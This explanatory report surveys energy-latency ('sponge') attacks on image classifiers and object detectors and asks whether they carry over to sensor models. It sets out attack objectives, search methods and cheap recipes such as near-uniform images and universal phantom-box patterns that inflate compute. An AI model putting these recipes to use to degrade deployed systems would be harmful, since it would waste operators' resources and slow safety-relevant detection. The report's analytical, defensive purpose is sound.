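# Energy-latency attacks on vision and language models, and whether they carry over to sensor-based and other resource-limited models

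## Why inputs of the same size can cost different amounts to process

An energy-latency attack makes a trained machine-learning model use more energy or time than usual to produce an answer. The attacker typically supplies an input of ordinary size whose content takes more energy or time to process, and the answer may well stay the same. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and gave the name "sponge examples" to inputs crafted to soak up as much energy or time as possible. Other researchers call the same family of attacks sponge attacks, latency attacks or slowdown attacks.

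Most of the early work was on models that process text or images. Neural networks also run on watches, phones, cars and battery-powered sensors, where there is less energy and time to spare. To tell whether the same attacks work there, we first need to know why the energy and time a network uses depend on its input.

### What a network does when it runs

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by stored numbers (the parameters), adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The parameters then stay fixed while the model processes new inputs. This phase is called the inference stage; NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

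Many networks use nearly the same time and energy for every input of a given size, because each input passes through the same layers and multiplications. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (2021), a survey of models that adapt their computation to the input, describes most widely used models as static, meaning that their sequence of operations and their parameters don't change after training. Time and energy can still vary with a static network, because hardware can skip some of its operations and many systems run other steps whose workload depends on the network's output.

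According to Shumailov and colleagues, the energy for one pass through a network depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the hardware performs and how often it fetches numbers from memory. In their simulation of a specialised chip, reading a 32-bit number from main memory uses 1,950 picojoules, more than 500 times the 3.7 picojoules used by a multiplication. An input that causes extra memory reads can therefore use much more energy than one would estimate from the number of multiplications alone.

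### Wrong answers, floods and expensive inputs

NIST classifies attacks by the kind of damage they do. An integrity violation makes the model give wrong answers, such as when someone alters a few pixels and an image classifier mistakes one object for another. A privacy compromise leaks the training data or the model itself. An availability breakdown keeps other users or processes from getting timely and reliable service, and energy-latency attacks belong in this category. The distinction matters because operators often monitor little besides accuracy. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy monitoring will miss an attack that leaves the predictions unchanged, as some are designed to do. Detecting such an attack requires monitoring running time, energy use or some other sign of unusual work.

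Flooding a server with requests also attacks availability, but through the number of requests rather than the computation each one takes. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists the two separately. *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of normal requests. *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers inputs that each take a lot of computation, including sponge examples, and MITRE notes that a few of these may be harder to detect than a flood. A limit on requests per minute stops a flood but does little against an attacker who makes each request take more computation. Gu and colleagues suggest that the closest equivalent in ordinary computing is the hash-collision attack, in which a small, well-formed piece of data triggers a program's slowest behaviour.

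MITRE's entry for costly queries also includes very long inputs. This report uses a narrower definition that excludes them, because a long document takes more energy and time to process than a short one whoever sends it, and no subtle weakness is involved. This section explains why two inputs of the same size can differ greatly in the energy and time they require.

### The gap between average and worst-case cost

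Shumailov and colleagues define the energy gap as the difference between a model's average and worst-case energy use on inputs that have the same number of characters or pixels and whose values are all within the permitted range. They attribute the gap to optimisation. Engineers design hardware and software to skip work that a typical input does not need, which lowers average energy use but leaves the worst case roughly unchanged. The attacker looks for inputs to which these shortcuts do not apply.

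"Worst case" is used loosely here. Most studies search for inputs that take a lot of energy or time to process and report the most demanding ones they found, but a better search might find worse. Gu and colleagues therefore reserve the phrase for a proven maximum.

The physics behind the gap fits on one line. The energy $E$ that a chip uses for a task is

$$E = (P_{\text{static}} + P_{\text{dynamic}}) \times t$$

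where $t$ is the running time. Static power is what the chip draws merely by being switched on, through current that leaks across its transistors. Dynamic power is what it draws by doing things, and it has factors of its own:

$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha \times C \times V^2 \times f$$

Here $\alpha$ is the activity ratio (roughly, how much of the circuit switches in each clock cycle), $C$ the electrical capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. Someone who can only send inputs cannot change the capacitance. Shumailov and colleagues list four quantities that such a person can influence: temperature, frequency, activity and time. They design their sponge examples to affect activity and time, which follow directly from the number of operations and memory accesses. Temperature and frequency change as a side effect, when the hardware heats up and slows its clock to cool down.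 The slower clock reduces power, but in their experiments the run lasted so much longer that total energy consumption went up.

An attacker can raise the circuit's activity only up to a physical limit, while running time is limited only by whatever cap the designer has set. For example, a hypothetical chip that draws 2 watts of static power and 8 watts of dynamic power, and takes 10 milliseconds per input, uses 100 millijoules per input. An input that raises activity by a quarter increases dynamic power to 10 watts and energy to 120 millijoules. If half of the circuit's possible activity was idle to begin with, an input that activates all of it increases energy to 180 millijoules, which is the maximum for that running time. An input that makes the model run ten times as long at the original power uses 1,000 millijoules, and a longer run would use more.

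Four features of present-day models give an attacker a hold on one term or the other:

- Many layers replace negative activations with zero, and some chips skip the multiplications and memory transfers that involve a zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros costs more.
- An object detector proposes a large number of boxes that might contain an object, and a later step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), compares them to weed out duplicates, so more candidate boxes mean more comparisons.
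- A language model handles text in pieces called tokens and typically runs once for every token it writes, so a text that breaks into more pieces, or draws a longer reply, costs more.
- Some networks have optional layers, which an easy input can skip or never reach, so an input that seems difficult all the way through uses every layer.

Zeros affect activity, and they also affect time on chips that finish sooner when they skip work. The other three affect time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists what each published attack tries to maximise or minimise, and most of its entries fall under one of these four. These four are not a complete list. Gu and colleagues add others, including trackers that carry objects over from one video frame to the next and queues on servers that many users share.

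### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the amplification factor, the cost of an attacked input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary one:

$$AF_M = \frac{M(\text{attacked input})}{M(\text{comparable ordinary input})}$$

$M$ can stand for energy, time, tokens, boxes or any other count of work, so a factor means little unless the measure is stated. Gu and colleagues also specify the denominator. If the attacker altered an ordinary input, the denominator is the value of $M$ for the original. Otherwise, it is the median over a set of ordinary inputs of about the same length, run on the same model and hardware with the same settings. A single hand-picked reference input could make the factor almost any size.

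The factor by which an attack increases one quantity can't be converted into the factor for another. For sponge examples against one English-to-German translation model, Shumailov and colleagues measured 27.84 times the usual energy on a graphics processor (GPU), 24.18 times the usual time on the same GPU, and 30.83 times the usual energy on their simulated chip. Those three factors are close, but Gu and colleagues found a much wider gap when they recalculated the effect of an attack on an object detector from its published measurements. The number of candidate boxes rose about 188-fold and the total processing time about 2.7-fold, because the boxes pass through only one stage of the system and the other stages take as long as before. Ranking the two attacks by their largest factor would put the detector attack far ahead, even though the translation attack increased processing time much more.

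A large factor can also be due largely to a small baseline. The highest figure in *Sponge Examples* is 6,000-fold, for the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service, which rose from about 1 millisecond to about 6 seconds. Six seconds is a serious delay, but if the ordinary request had taken 100 milliseconds, the same delay would have given a factor of only 60. It is safer to consider the absolute figures along with the ratio.

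### What the attacker knows and when the attack happens

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three attackers by what they know and can measure.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can calculate how a small change to the input would change the activations in every layer. The attacker can use this calculation to adjust the input step by step so that it takes more energy or time to process. Letters in a text can't be changed by small amounts, but the attacker can still use the parameters to estimate how much energy or time each candidate input would take.

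A black-box attacker knows none of this but can send the model unlimited inputs and measure the response time or energy use. Shumailov and colleagues gave this attacker a genetic algorithm that can run on response times alone. It starts from a pool of random inputs, measures each, keeps the tenth that took the most time or energy, recombines and slightly alters them to form the next pool, and repeats.

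A blind attacker can neither look inside the target nor measure it, and has to reuse sponge examples made on some other system. (NIST's category of black-box attacks covers this case as well; keeping it apart is useful because a blind attacker depends wholly on old inputs working in a new place.)

How much access a real energy-latency attack needs is less settled than NIST's definition suggests. NIST describes these attacks as requiring only black-box access, but 18 of the 21 entries for inference-stage attacks in the table compiled by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. The survey marks only six of those 18 as transferable to other architectures in a black-box setting. Most of the published factors therefore show what an attacker with detailed knowledge of the model can do, and are weaker evidence of what an outsider who can only time its responses could achieve.

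These three attackers all work at the inference stage, choosing the model's inputs without changing the model. In sponge poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with training so that the finished model uses extra energy or time on ordinary inputs. This requires access to the training process, which an outsider may get when a company hires someone else to train its model or when many devices train one together. Gu and colleagues explain that an attack through the input ends when the input is withdrawn, and a defender can inspect that input. A poisoned model stays wasteful, and because its inputs are normal, inspecting them doesn't reveal the attack. A successful poisoning therefore shows that a model of that design can be made wasteful, but not that anyone could craft an input that makes an honestly trained copy wasteful, since the poisoner has changed the parameters and someone who only sends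 inputs cannot.

### Three things that "transfer" can mean

Researchers say that an attack transfers when it works somewhere other than where they developed it, and the word covers three rather different claims.

An input that makes one model use more energy and time can do the same to another. Shumailov and colleagues tested this with sponge examples made for one translation model. The examples raised that model's energy use and processing time by factors between 26 and 43, but raised those of three other translation models by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3.

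The same input can also increase processing time or energy use on other hardware, and the results for this were stronger. Inputs that Shumailov and colleagues evolved only to increase processing time on a GPU also raised the energy use of their simulated chip, presumably because extra tokens mean extra work on any machine. An attack that reduces the number of zeros in a model's computation is less likely to carry over, because it only works on chips that skip zeros.

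Both of these are input transfer, which is mostly irrelevant to models that read sensors. A sponge example for a translation model is a string of characters. A network that recognises walking or climbing stairs from a watch's accelerometer expects a short series of numbers, so it can't take that string as input.

The question still open for sensors is method transfer, meaning whether an attack method works in a new domain once the attacker has crafted new inputs for it. The table by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues does little to answer this, since every entry, at either stage, is labeled as computer vision or language processing (an attack on lidar counts as vision, one on speech recognition as language). *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that earlier work concentrated on those two fields and overlooked small models that run on sensor data.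 Its experiments, on models that classify human movement, used poisoned training, so they provide evidence about method transfer for poisoning but not for crafted inputs.

A crafted input can make a sensor model use more time or energy only if three conditions hold: the model has at least one feature that makes the amount of computation vary, some permissible pattern of readings can trigger that feature, and the device takes longer or uses more energy to do the extra work. An activity recogniser that gives one label per stretch of data has no boxes to compare and no text to generate, so its computation can vary only through the number of zero activations and, if its designer included any, optional layers.

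## Image classifiers: inputs that leave fewer zeros in the network

Most image classifiers work on pictures of one fixed size. Software crops or scales each picture first, and the network then applies the same layers to all of them. An attacker can't make such a network run for more steps, so Shumailov and colleagues went after its zeros instead. They looked for pictures that raise the activation density, which is the share of a network's internal values that are not zero. (Activation sparsity is the share that are.)

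### How zeros save energy

The zeros come from a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which many vision networks apply after most of their layers:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

A ReLU step replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In ResNet-18, a common 18-layer classifier, about 40% of the values that leave the ReLU steps are zeros when the inputs are ordinary photographs.

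Multiplying a zero activation by the next layer's weights gives zero, so a chip with the right circuitry can skip the multiplication. It can also compress the zeros to move less data to and from main memory. Skipping a memory access saves far more energy than skipping a multiplication, over 500 times as much in the chip that Shumailov and colleagues simulated.

Their simulator counts the multiplications and memory accesses that an input causes, then adds up the energy using published measurements for older, 45-nanometre chips. It does not give reliable running times. Most of the energy figures below are estimates of this kind rather than measurements from a device.

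This kind of attack has little effect on a network without ReLU. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, a paper on raising energy use by altering a trained model's parameters, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers but doesn't set them to zero. The possible increase in energy use became insignificant because the chip had few zeros to skip even before the attack.

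### Two ways to search for a costly image

Shumailov and colleagues adapted their genetic algorithm to pictures, starting from 1,000 images of random noise and running it for 1,000 rounds. A white-box attacker can score the images by the number of zeros inside the network instead of measuring time or energy. To combine two of the best images, $A$ and $B$, the algorithm draws a random mask of zeros and ones and takes each pixel from one or the other:

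$$\text{child} = A \times \text{mask} + B \times (1 - \text{mask})$$

The next step is to alter some of the child's pixels at random. At first, the researchers added noise to every pixel, which lowered the density of good candidates to nearly that of pure noise. Pure noise produces very low density, perhaps because it contains few of the features that a classifier has learned to pick out. The researchers therefore altered only 1% of the pixels each time. They also noticed that density depends on what the picture shows, so they kept the pool varied by including images from at least 20 classes.

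The second method requires the model's parameters. It computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activations, adjusts the whole image accordingly and repeats. The optimiser, a standard one called L-BFGS, minimises

$$-\sum_{a_l \in A} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $A$ is the set of all such lists, and $\lVert a_l \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising this quantity makes the activations larger.

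The attacker needs more activations to be nonzero, but the norm can also grow because a few activations get larger. In a layer with four activations, the values (3, 0, 0, 0) have a norm of 3 and let the chip skip three of them, while (1, 1, 1, 1) have a norm of 2 and let it skip none. The first set scores higher on the attacker's objective even though it takes less computation. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) reports the same problem in an attack on training, where using this norm made the activations larger but did not increase the share that were nonzero.

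An objective that counts non-zero values would fit better, but a count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Sponge poisoning uses a smooth stand-in, which te Lintelo and colleagues set out as follows for an activation $\phi$:

$$\frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2 + \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.0001$, an activation of 0 contributes 0, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.99, and an activation of 10 contributes almost 1. The hundredfold increase from 0.1 to 10 therefore adds only about 0.01.

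In 2020 Sarada Krithivasan and colleagues had already used a smooth count of another kind to attack images. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, they maximised

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a_l \in A} \lVert a_l \rVert_0 - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{ce}$$

where $\lVert a_l \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero values in a layer and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is a penalty that grows when the network gives the wrong label. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the label matters. They also limited how far the picture could depart from the original. Shumailov and colleagues imposed neither condition, and their images look plainly artificial.

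### A few percent, and a ceiling close by

The original tests covered seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Shumailov and colleagues summarise the effect as a 1 to 3% increase in energy use over natural images. The table below shows the changes in their energy readings. The last column shows how much more energy the average photograph would use on a chip that skipped no operations.

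| Model | Photographs (mJ) | Genetic search | Gradient search | Extra cost with no skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | +0.1% | +3.1% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 | +0.2% | +2.6% | 19% |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 | +0.5% | +2.2% | 19% |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 | +1.6% | +3.6% | 32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 | +1.7% | +2.2% | 41% |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 | +2.1% | +1.2% | 34% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 85.1 | −0.7% | +2.9% | 22% |

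The genetic algorithm barely increased energy use on the three ResNets. On MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, its images took slightly less energy to process than ordinary photographs.

The last column follows from what Shumailov and colleagues call the energy ratio, the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it. For photographs in ResNet-18 the ratio is 0.871. An attacker who removed every zero would bring it to 1, so the largest possible amplification factor for energy is

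$$\frac{1}{0.871} \approx 1.148$$

or about 15% more than the average photograph. No cleverer search can get past this limit, because the chip has nothing left to stop skipping. In absolute terms the average photograph costs 51.7 millijoules and the limit is 59.4. The gradient method reached 53.4, about a fifth of the way.

The energy ratio is 0.871 even though 40% of the values leaving ReLU are zeros, because the network also holds many values that have not just been through ReLU, and few of those are zero. Across the whole of ResNet-18, the density for photographs is 0.869, close to the energy ratio. Density after ReLU therefore overstates an attack's strength. The gradient method raised that density from 0.596 to 0.685, an increase of 15%, while energy rose by 3%.

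The true limit on non-zero values in the DenseNets is lower than the table suggests. Shumailov and colleagues pushed the full range of permitted pixel values through each network and recorded which internal values always stayed at zero. No image can make more than 81.1% of the values non-zero in DenseNet-161, compared with 98.1% in ResNet-18. They calculated these limits for full-precision arithmetic and expect lower ones on hardware that uses fewer bits per number.

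The attacker's crafted images also have to use more energy than ordinary pictures, whose energy use varies by subject. In ResNet-18, howler monkeys and greenhouses are among the densest classes, while wings and spotlights are among the sparsest. Shumailov and colleagues point out that someone could waste energy without crafting any images, by sending photographs from the classes that use the most energy.

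They could not confirm the effect on a GPU. The chip changed its performance mode as it heated and cooled, and the energy readings had a standard deviation of over 15%, several times the difference they were trying to detect.

Readings were steadier on a CPU running MobileNet-V2. The researchers waited for the temperature to settle, which took about 30,000 images, and ran photographs, random noise and crafted images in random order. A statistical test could then tell the three kinds apart after 100 to 300 measurements of each. Crafted images used 1.5% more energy, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that means more than photographs or more than noise. It reports a corresponding increase of over 7% on the simulated chip. For the gradient method, the simulated energies are 8.3% above noise and 2.9% above photographs, so noise is the likelier baseline. If so, crafted images probably used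 less than 1.5% more energy than photographs on the CPU.

### Why flat images produce fewer zeros

The 2021 experiments did not establish what the images that raised energy use had in common. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that images from both search methods tended to have flat areas of a single colour, as did the ImageNet photographs with the highest activation density. They traced the effect through three operations that often occur in sequence in vision networks.

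The first is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Kernels typically respond to a pattern. For example, one with weights (−1, 0, 1) gives 200 where three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 100 and 200, and gives 0 where all three are 100. A busy picture therefore produces a wider spread of outputs than a flat one, whose outputs bunch around zero.

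Batch normalisation comes next. It rescales and shifts the outputs of each kernel (each "channel") with numbers that stay fixed after training:

$$bn(x) = \frac{x - \hat{\mu}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma} + \epsilon}} \cdot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and variance that the channel had during training, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned. ReLU then sets whatever is negative to zero. To find the dividing line, Müller and Quiring set $bn(x)$ to zero and solve for $x$, which gives the channel's zero threshold:

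$$\theta = \hat{\mu} - \frac{\beta \sqrt{\hat{\sigma} + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is positive, every convolution output above $\theta$ survives ReLU and every output below it becomes zero.

An invented channel with $\hat{\mu} = 0$, $\sqrt{\hat{\sigma} + \epsilon} = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ has a threshold of −0.6. A busy image might produce convolution outputs of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Batch normalisation turns them into −1.2, −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, and ReLU sets the first two to zero, for a density of 50%. A flat image might produce −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. These become 0.2, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, which are all positive, so ReLU keeps them and the density is 100%.

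If $\beta$ were −0.3, the threshold would be +0.6 and all four of the flat image's values would become zero, while the busy image would still keep two. A flat image therefore keeps either all of a channel's values or none of them. It leaves fewer zeros overall because negative thresholds were more common than positive ones in the networks that Müller and Quiring examined.

They checked this account on ResNet-18 with 100 images crafted by the gradient method, 100 noise images and the 100 photographs with the lowest density. The crafted images did produce values with narrower distributions closer to zero, and batch normalisation turned more of these values positive.

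The attack is limited because the input has less influence on deeper layers. Flat images also can't reduce the zeros in every channel, since a layer's kernels respond to different patterns. But the early layers, where the input has more influence, held the most activations in the models that te Lintelo and colleagues attacked, so the attack could waste the most energy there.

The mechanism also works in reverse. Müller and Quiring trained ResNet-18 further on 2,510 unusually flat photographs, and sparsity on other flat photographs rose by 4.5% on average. The negative thresholds moved up slightly, as expected from the explanation. The same amount of extra training on randomly chosen photographs had no such effect.

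The argument does not depend on the input being an image. A network that applies convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU to accelerometer readings also has a threshold for each channel below which ReLU outputs zero, and an accelerometer on a motionless wrist produces a nearly flat signal. But training sets the thresholds, so whether stillness would use more or less energy than movement depends on the model.

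### Costly images without a search

After finding that flatness mattered, Müller and Quiring replaced the searches with two much simpler methods. One ranks a collection of photographs by density and keeps the top 100. The other draws every pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2/255 of the full brightness range, which gives a nearly uniform grey or black picture. The slight variation helps because a defender could easily spot the same blank image sent repeatedly.

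They tested the same seven architectures as Shumailov and colleagues. The figures are average densities after ReLU, so higher means fewer zeros.

| Model | Noise | Photographs | Genetic search | Gradient search | Top 100 photographs | Near-uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
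| ResNet-101 | 0.473 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.497 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.395 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.564 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

Near-uniform images raised density the most on three of the seven models and came close to the best method on most of the others. The best method for each model raised density by 10 to 20% over photographs. Müller and Quiring report only density, not energy. In the 2021 simulations of ResNet-18, a density increase of 0.089 came with 3.1% more energy, so their largest increase, 0.118, would probably mean about 4% more.

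The larger change is in the attacker's effort. Generating one image took 25 to 106 minutes with the genetic algorithm and 23 to 136 minutes with the gradient method, depending on the model, while generating a near-uniform image took practically no time.

Müller and Quiring tested the images chosen for each model on all the other models and found that they generally raised density there too. They expected this because every model they tested contains the same sequence of batch normalisation and ReLU.

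They then ranked all 50,000 validation photographs by density in each model and compared the rankings in pairs. The average Kendall's τ, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.636. This means that two models rank a random pair of photographs in the same order about 82% of the time. Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2021, when their crafted images raised density in every other network they tried except MobileNet.

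An attacker can therefore raise energy use by sending nearly blank pictures, without knowing the model's parameters or taking any measurements, at least against image classifiers of this type. The increase is still a few percent, and it depends on a chip that skips zeros.

### What happened when others repeated the attacks

Müller and Quiring reimplemented both 2021 searches and compared the resulting densities with the published ones. The average difference was 0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for the gradient method. They consider these differences small enough to validate their setup.

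Those differences are small compared with a density of 0.6, but not compared with the effect of the attack. In the 2021 results, the genetic algorithm raised density by an average of only 0.011 over photographs. In Müller and Quiring's results, it raised density by 0.071, partly because their crafted images produced higher density and partly because their photographs produced lower density. The re-test supports the claim that crafted images can raise density, but it does not reproduce the size of the genetic algorithm's effect, which was much larger than in the original.

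Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran a broader comparison, on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 with two collections of smaller pictures, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Their average energy figures correspond to these changes from ordinary test images:

| Model and pictures | Gradient search | Genetic search | Near-uniform images | Krithivasan's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.1% | +1.3% | +2.2% | +0.2% |
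| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | −5.3% | +1.7% | +3.1% | +0.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | −0.6% | −0.1% | −1.3% | +0.8% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | −4.0% | −0.4% | +0.5% | +0.2% |

The gradient method, the stronger of the two in 2021, produced images that took less energy to process than ordinary ones in three of the four cases. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser's sensitivity to its starting point. The objective may also contribute, because it rewards large activations even when there are few of them.

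Near-uniform images were the most effective attack on ResNet-18, but they increased energy use by at most 0.5% on MobileNet-V2. On that network, one ordinary test image took more energy to process than the average image from any of the four attacks. An attacker would therefore have done better to select high-energy ordinary images than to craft new ones.

Krithivasan's method is the only one of the four that tries to keep the correct label, and this constraint removed most of the energy increase. Its largest increase was 0.8%, and accuracy on the altered images fell from 94% to 21%. An operator who monitors accuracy would notice that drop long before noticing the extra energy use.

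In 2024, te Lintelo and colleagues left the 2021 attack out of their comparisons, saying it was harder to reproduce because its code was not public. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they had released their attack code and simulator, and te Lintelo and colleagues used that simulator for their own measurements.

### Which hardware skips zero activations

All of these percentages are based on a chip that skips zero activations. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that image classifiers are vulnerable only on devices that exploit individual zeros.

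A sponge example changes a network's activations, not its weights, so it can only affect hardware or software that checks for zero activations as the network runs. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, can speed up a network in which two out of every four weights are zero, but this speed-up does not depend on the input because the weights are the same for every picture.

Several research accelerators and a 2021 design for the neural processor in Samsung's flagship phones take advantage of zero activations, according to Müller and Quiring. They also describe a 2020 convolution algorithm that does this in software on ordinary CPUs, so the same processor might be vulnerable when running one program and unaffected when running another. Shumailov and colleagues report that Google's TPUs did not exploit sparsity at the time they wrote.

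These examples are several years old, and a newer chip labelled "sparsity support" may skip only zero weights, not zero activations. Fewer zeros make little or no difference to a phone's or watch's battery unless the chip and its software skip zero activations and the model uses ReLU, so anyone assessing a device needs to check both.

The attack's effect on speed is less certain than its effect on energy. Te Lintelo and colleagues reason that skipping fewer operations must also make the network run longer, but they measured only energy because time is harder to measure precisely. A chip that handles many activations in parallel may finish no sooner when some of them are zero, so the attack would increase its power draw but not its response time.

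## Object detectors: inputs that produce too many candidate boxes

An image classifier gives one label per picture, while an object detector locates each object and returns a list of labelled boxes whose length depends on the scene. Removing duplicate boxes takes longer when more candidates look plausible, and an attacker can craft pictures that produce thousands of plausible candidates.

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) first tried to slow down YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, by reducing the number of zero activations, as Shumailov and colleagues had done. This failed because for most images the vast majority of activations were already non-zero, so they targeted the candidate boxes instead.

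### How a detector proposes and discards boxes

YOLO lays grids over an image and makes a fixed number of predictions in each cell. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, YOLOv5 uses grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells and predicts three boxes per cell. That makes (6,400 + 1,600 + 400) × 3 = 25,200 candidates, regardless of what the image shows. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (the network's confidence that the box contains an object) and a score for each class of object.

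Software then multiplies the objectness score by the best class score and drops every candidate whose product falls below a threshold, 0.25 by default. In an ordinary street scene around a hundred candidates survive, and several of them usually surround the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It measures overlap by "intersection over union" (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which is 0 for separate boxes and 1 for identical ones. The simplest version works like this:

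```
function NMS(boxes, overlap_limit):
    sort boxes from highest to lowest confidence
    kept = empty list
    while boxes is not empty:
        best = take the first box out of boxes
        add best to kept
        for each box b still in boxes:
            if IoU(best, b) > overlap_limit:
                remove b from boxes
    return kept
```

If all $n$ boxes coincide, the first round removes everything else after $n - 1$ comparisons. If no two boxes overlap much, nothing ever drops out, and the number of comparisons is

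$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work. Shapira and colleagues call this worst case factorial, but that is a mistake, since the rounds add up rather than multiply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, give the cost as quadratic.

Chen and colleagues also point out that the usual GPU implementation computes the overlap of every pair before it prunes anything, so it gains little when boxes coincide. They model its running time as

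$$T = s\,(|C|^2 + |B||C|)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of boxes entering NMS, $|B|$ the number leaving it and $s$ a constant for the device. Since $|B|$ can't exceed $|C|$, the surviving boxes can at most double the time. The formula applies only to large numbers of boxes. With few boxes, the fixed overhead of running the step takes up nearly all the time.

### Phantom Sponges: one pattern for every frame

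Shapira and colleagues wanted to slow down object detection on live video, which leaves no time to compute a new attack for each frame. So they looked for a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that an attacker adds to every image. Their attacker knows the model's parameters and alters the image digitally, after the camera captures it. They trained the pattern on 1,500 photographs from the Berkeley DeepDrive driving dataset and tested it on 500 others.

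The optimiser adjusts the pattern to minimise a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the training pictures:

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{max objects}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{box area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{max IoU}}$$

The first term brings more boxes into NMS. For each candidate that would fail the confidence filter, it measures the shortfall:

$$T_{\text{conf}} - (\text{objectness} \times \text{score for the target class})$$

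A candidate with an objectness of 0.2 and a "car" score of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.1, which is 0.15 below the default threshold of 0.25. Raising a candidate's confidence above the threshold does not improve the attack's objective any further, so the optimiser concentrates on candidates that are still below it.

The second term is the average area of the boxes that pass the filter. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS removes fewer of them, and they leave room for more. The third term helps preserve the real detections. For each object found in the clean picture, it adds 1 minus the IoU between that object's box and the best-matching box in the attacked picture.

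Adding phantom objects tends to disturb the detection of real ones, so the first and third terms conflict. With no weight on the third term, 19,200 candidates reached NMS and its running time rose from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. A fainter pattern with more weight on the third term preserved 77% of them, with 9,000 candidates and an NMS time of 13 milliseconds. The protective patterns left the centre of the frame almost untouched and filled the edges, typically sky and road, with tiny phantom cars. This works less well on general photographs, where objects can be anywhere. A separate pattern that Shapira and colleagues trained on one such collection, with the same settings, produced only 3,000 candidates.

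Shapira and colleagues tested the pattern that had preserved 18% of the objects on 15 driving videos. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. They report a 251% increase in time per frame, but the correct figure is 152%, because the new time is about 2.5 times the old one. The pattern that had preserved 77% of the objects increased total time by only 45%, so an attacker who wants to keep most detections intact has to accept a smaller delay.

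The patterns worked only on detectors they had been trained on. The pattern made for YOLOv5 produced 10 candidates on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, fewer than a clean picture normally does. A pattern trained on all three versions produced between 11,800 and 14,500 on each. One trained on two versions worked on those two and failed on the third.

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) modifies the box-area term and reports an increase of up to 550% in NMS time on the small version of YOLOv5. The increase for the whole detector would be smaller, since this figure covers only NMS.

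### Overload: more boxes on a smaller computer

Chen and colleagues dropped the terms for area and overlap. If the number of boxes entering NMS determines most of its running time, they reasoned, an attacker needn't care how many come out. Their objective simply pushes up the confidence of all the candidates:

$$\max_x \sum_i F(\text{confidence}_i)$$

where $x$ is the picture and $F$ is any function that increases with confidence. This saves the attacker a great deal of computation, since tracking the overlap between thousands of pairs takes a lot of memory. They could craft 16 pictures together in about three minutes, while Daedalus, an earlier attack that tracks overlaps, took about 145 minutes for ten.

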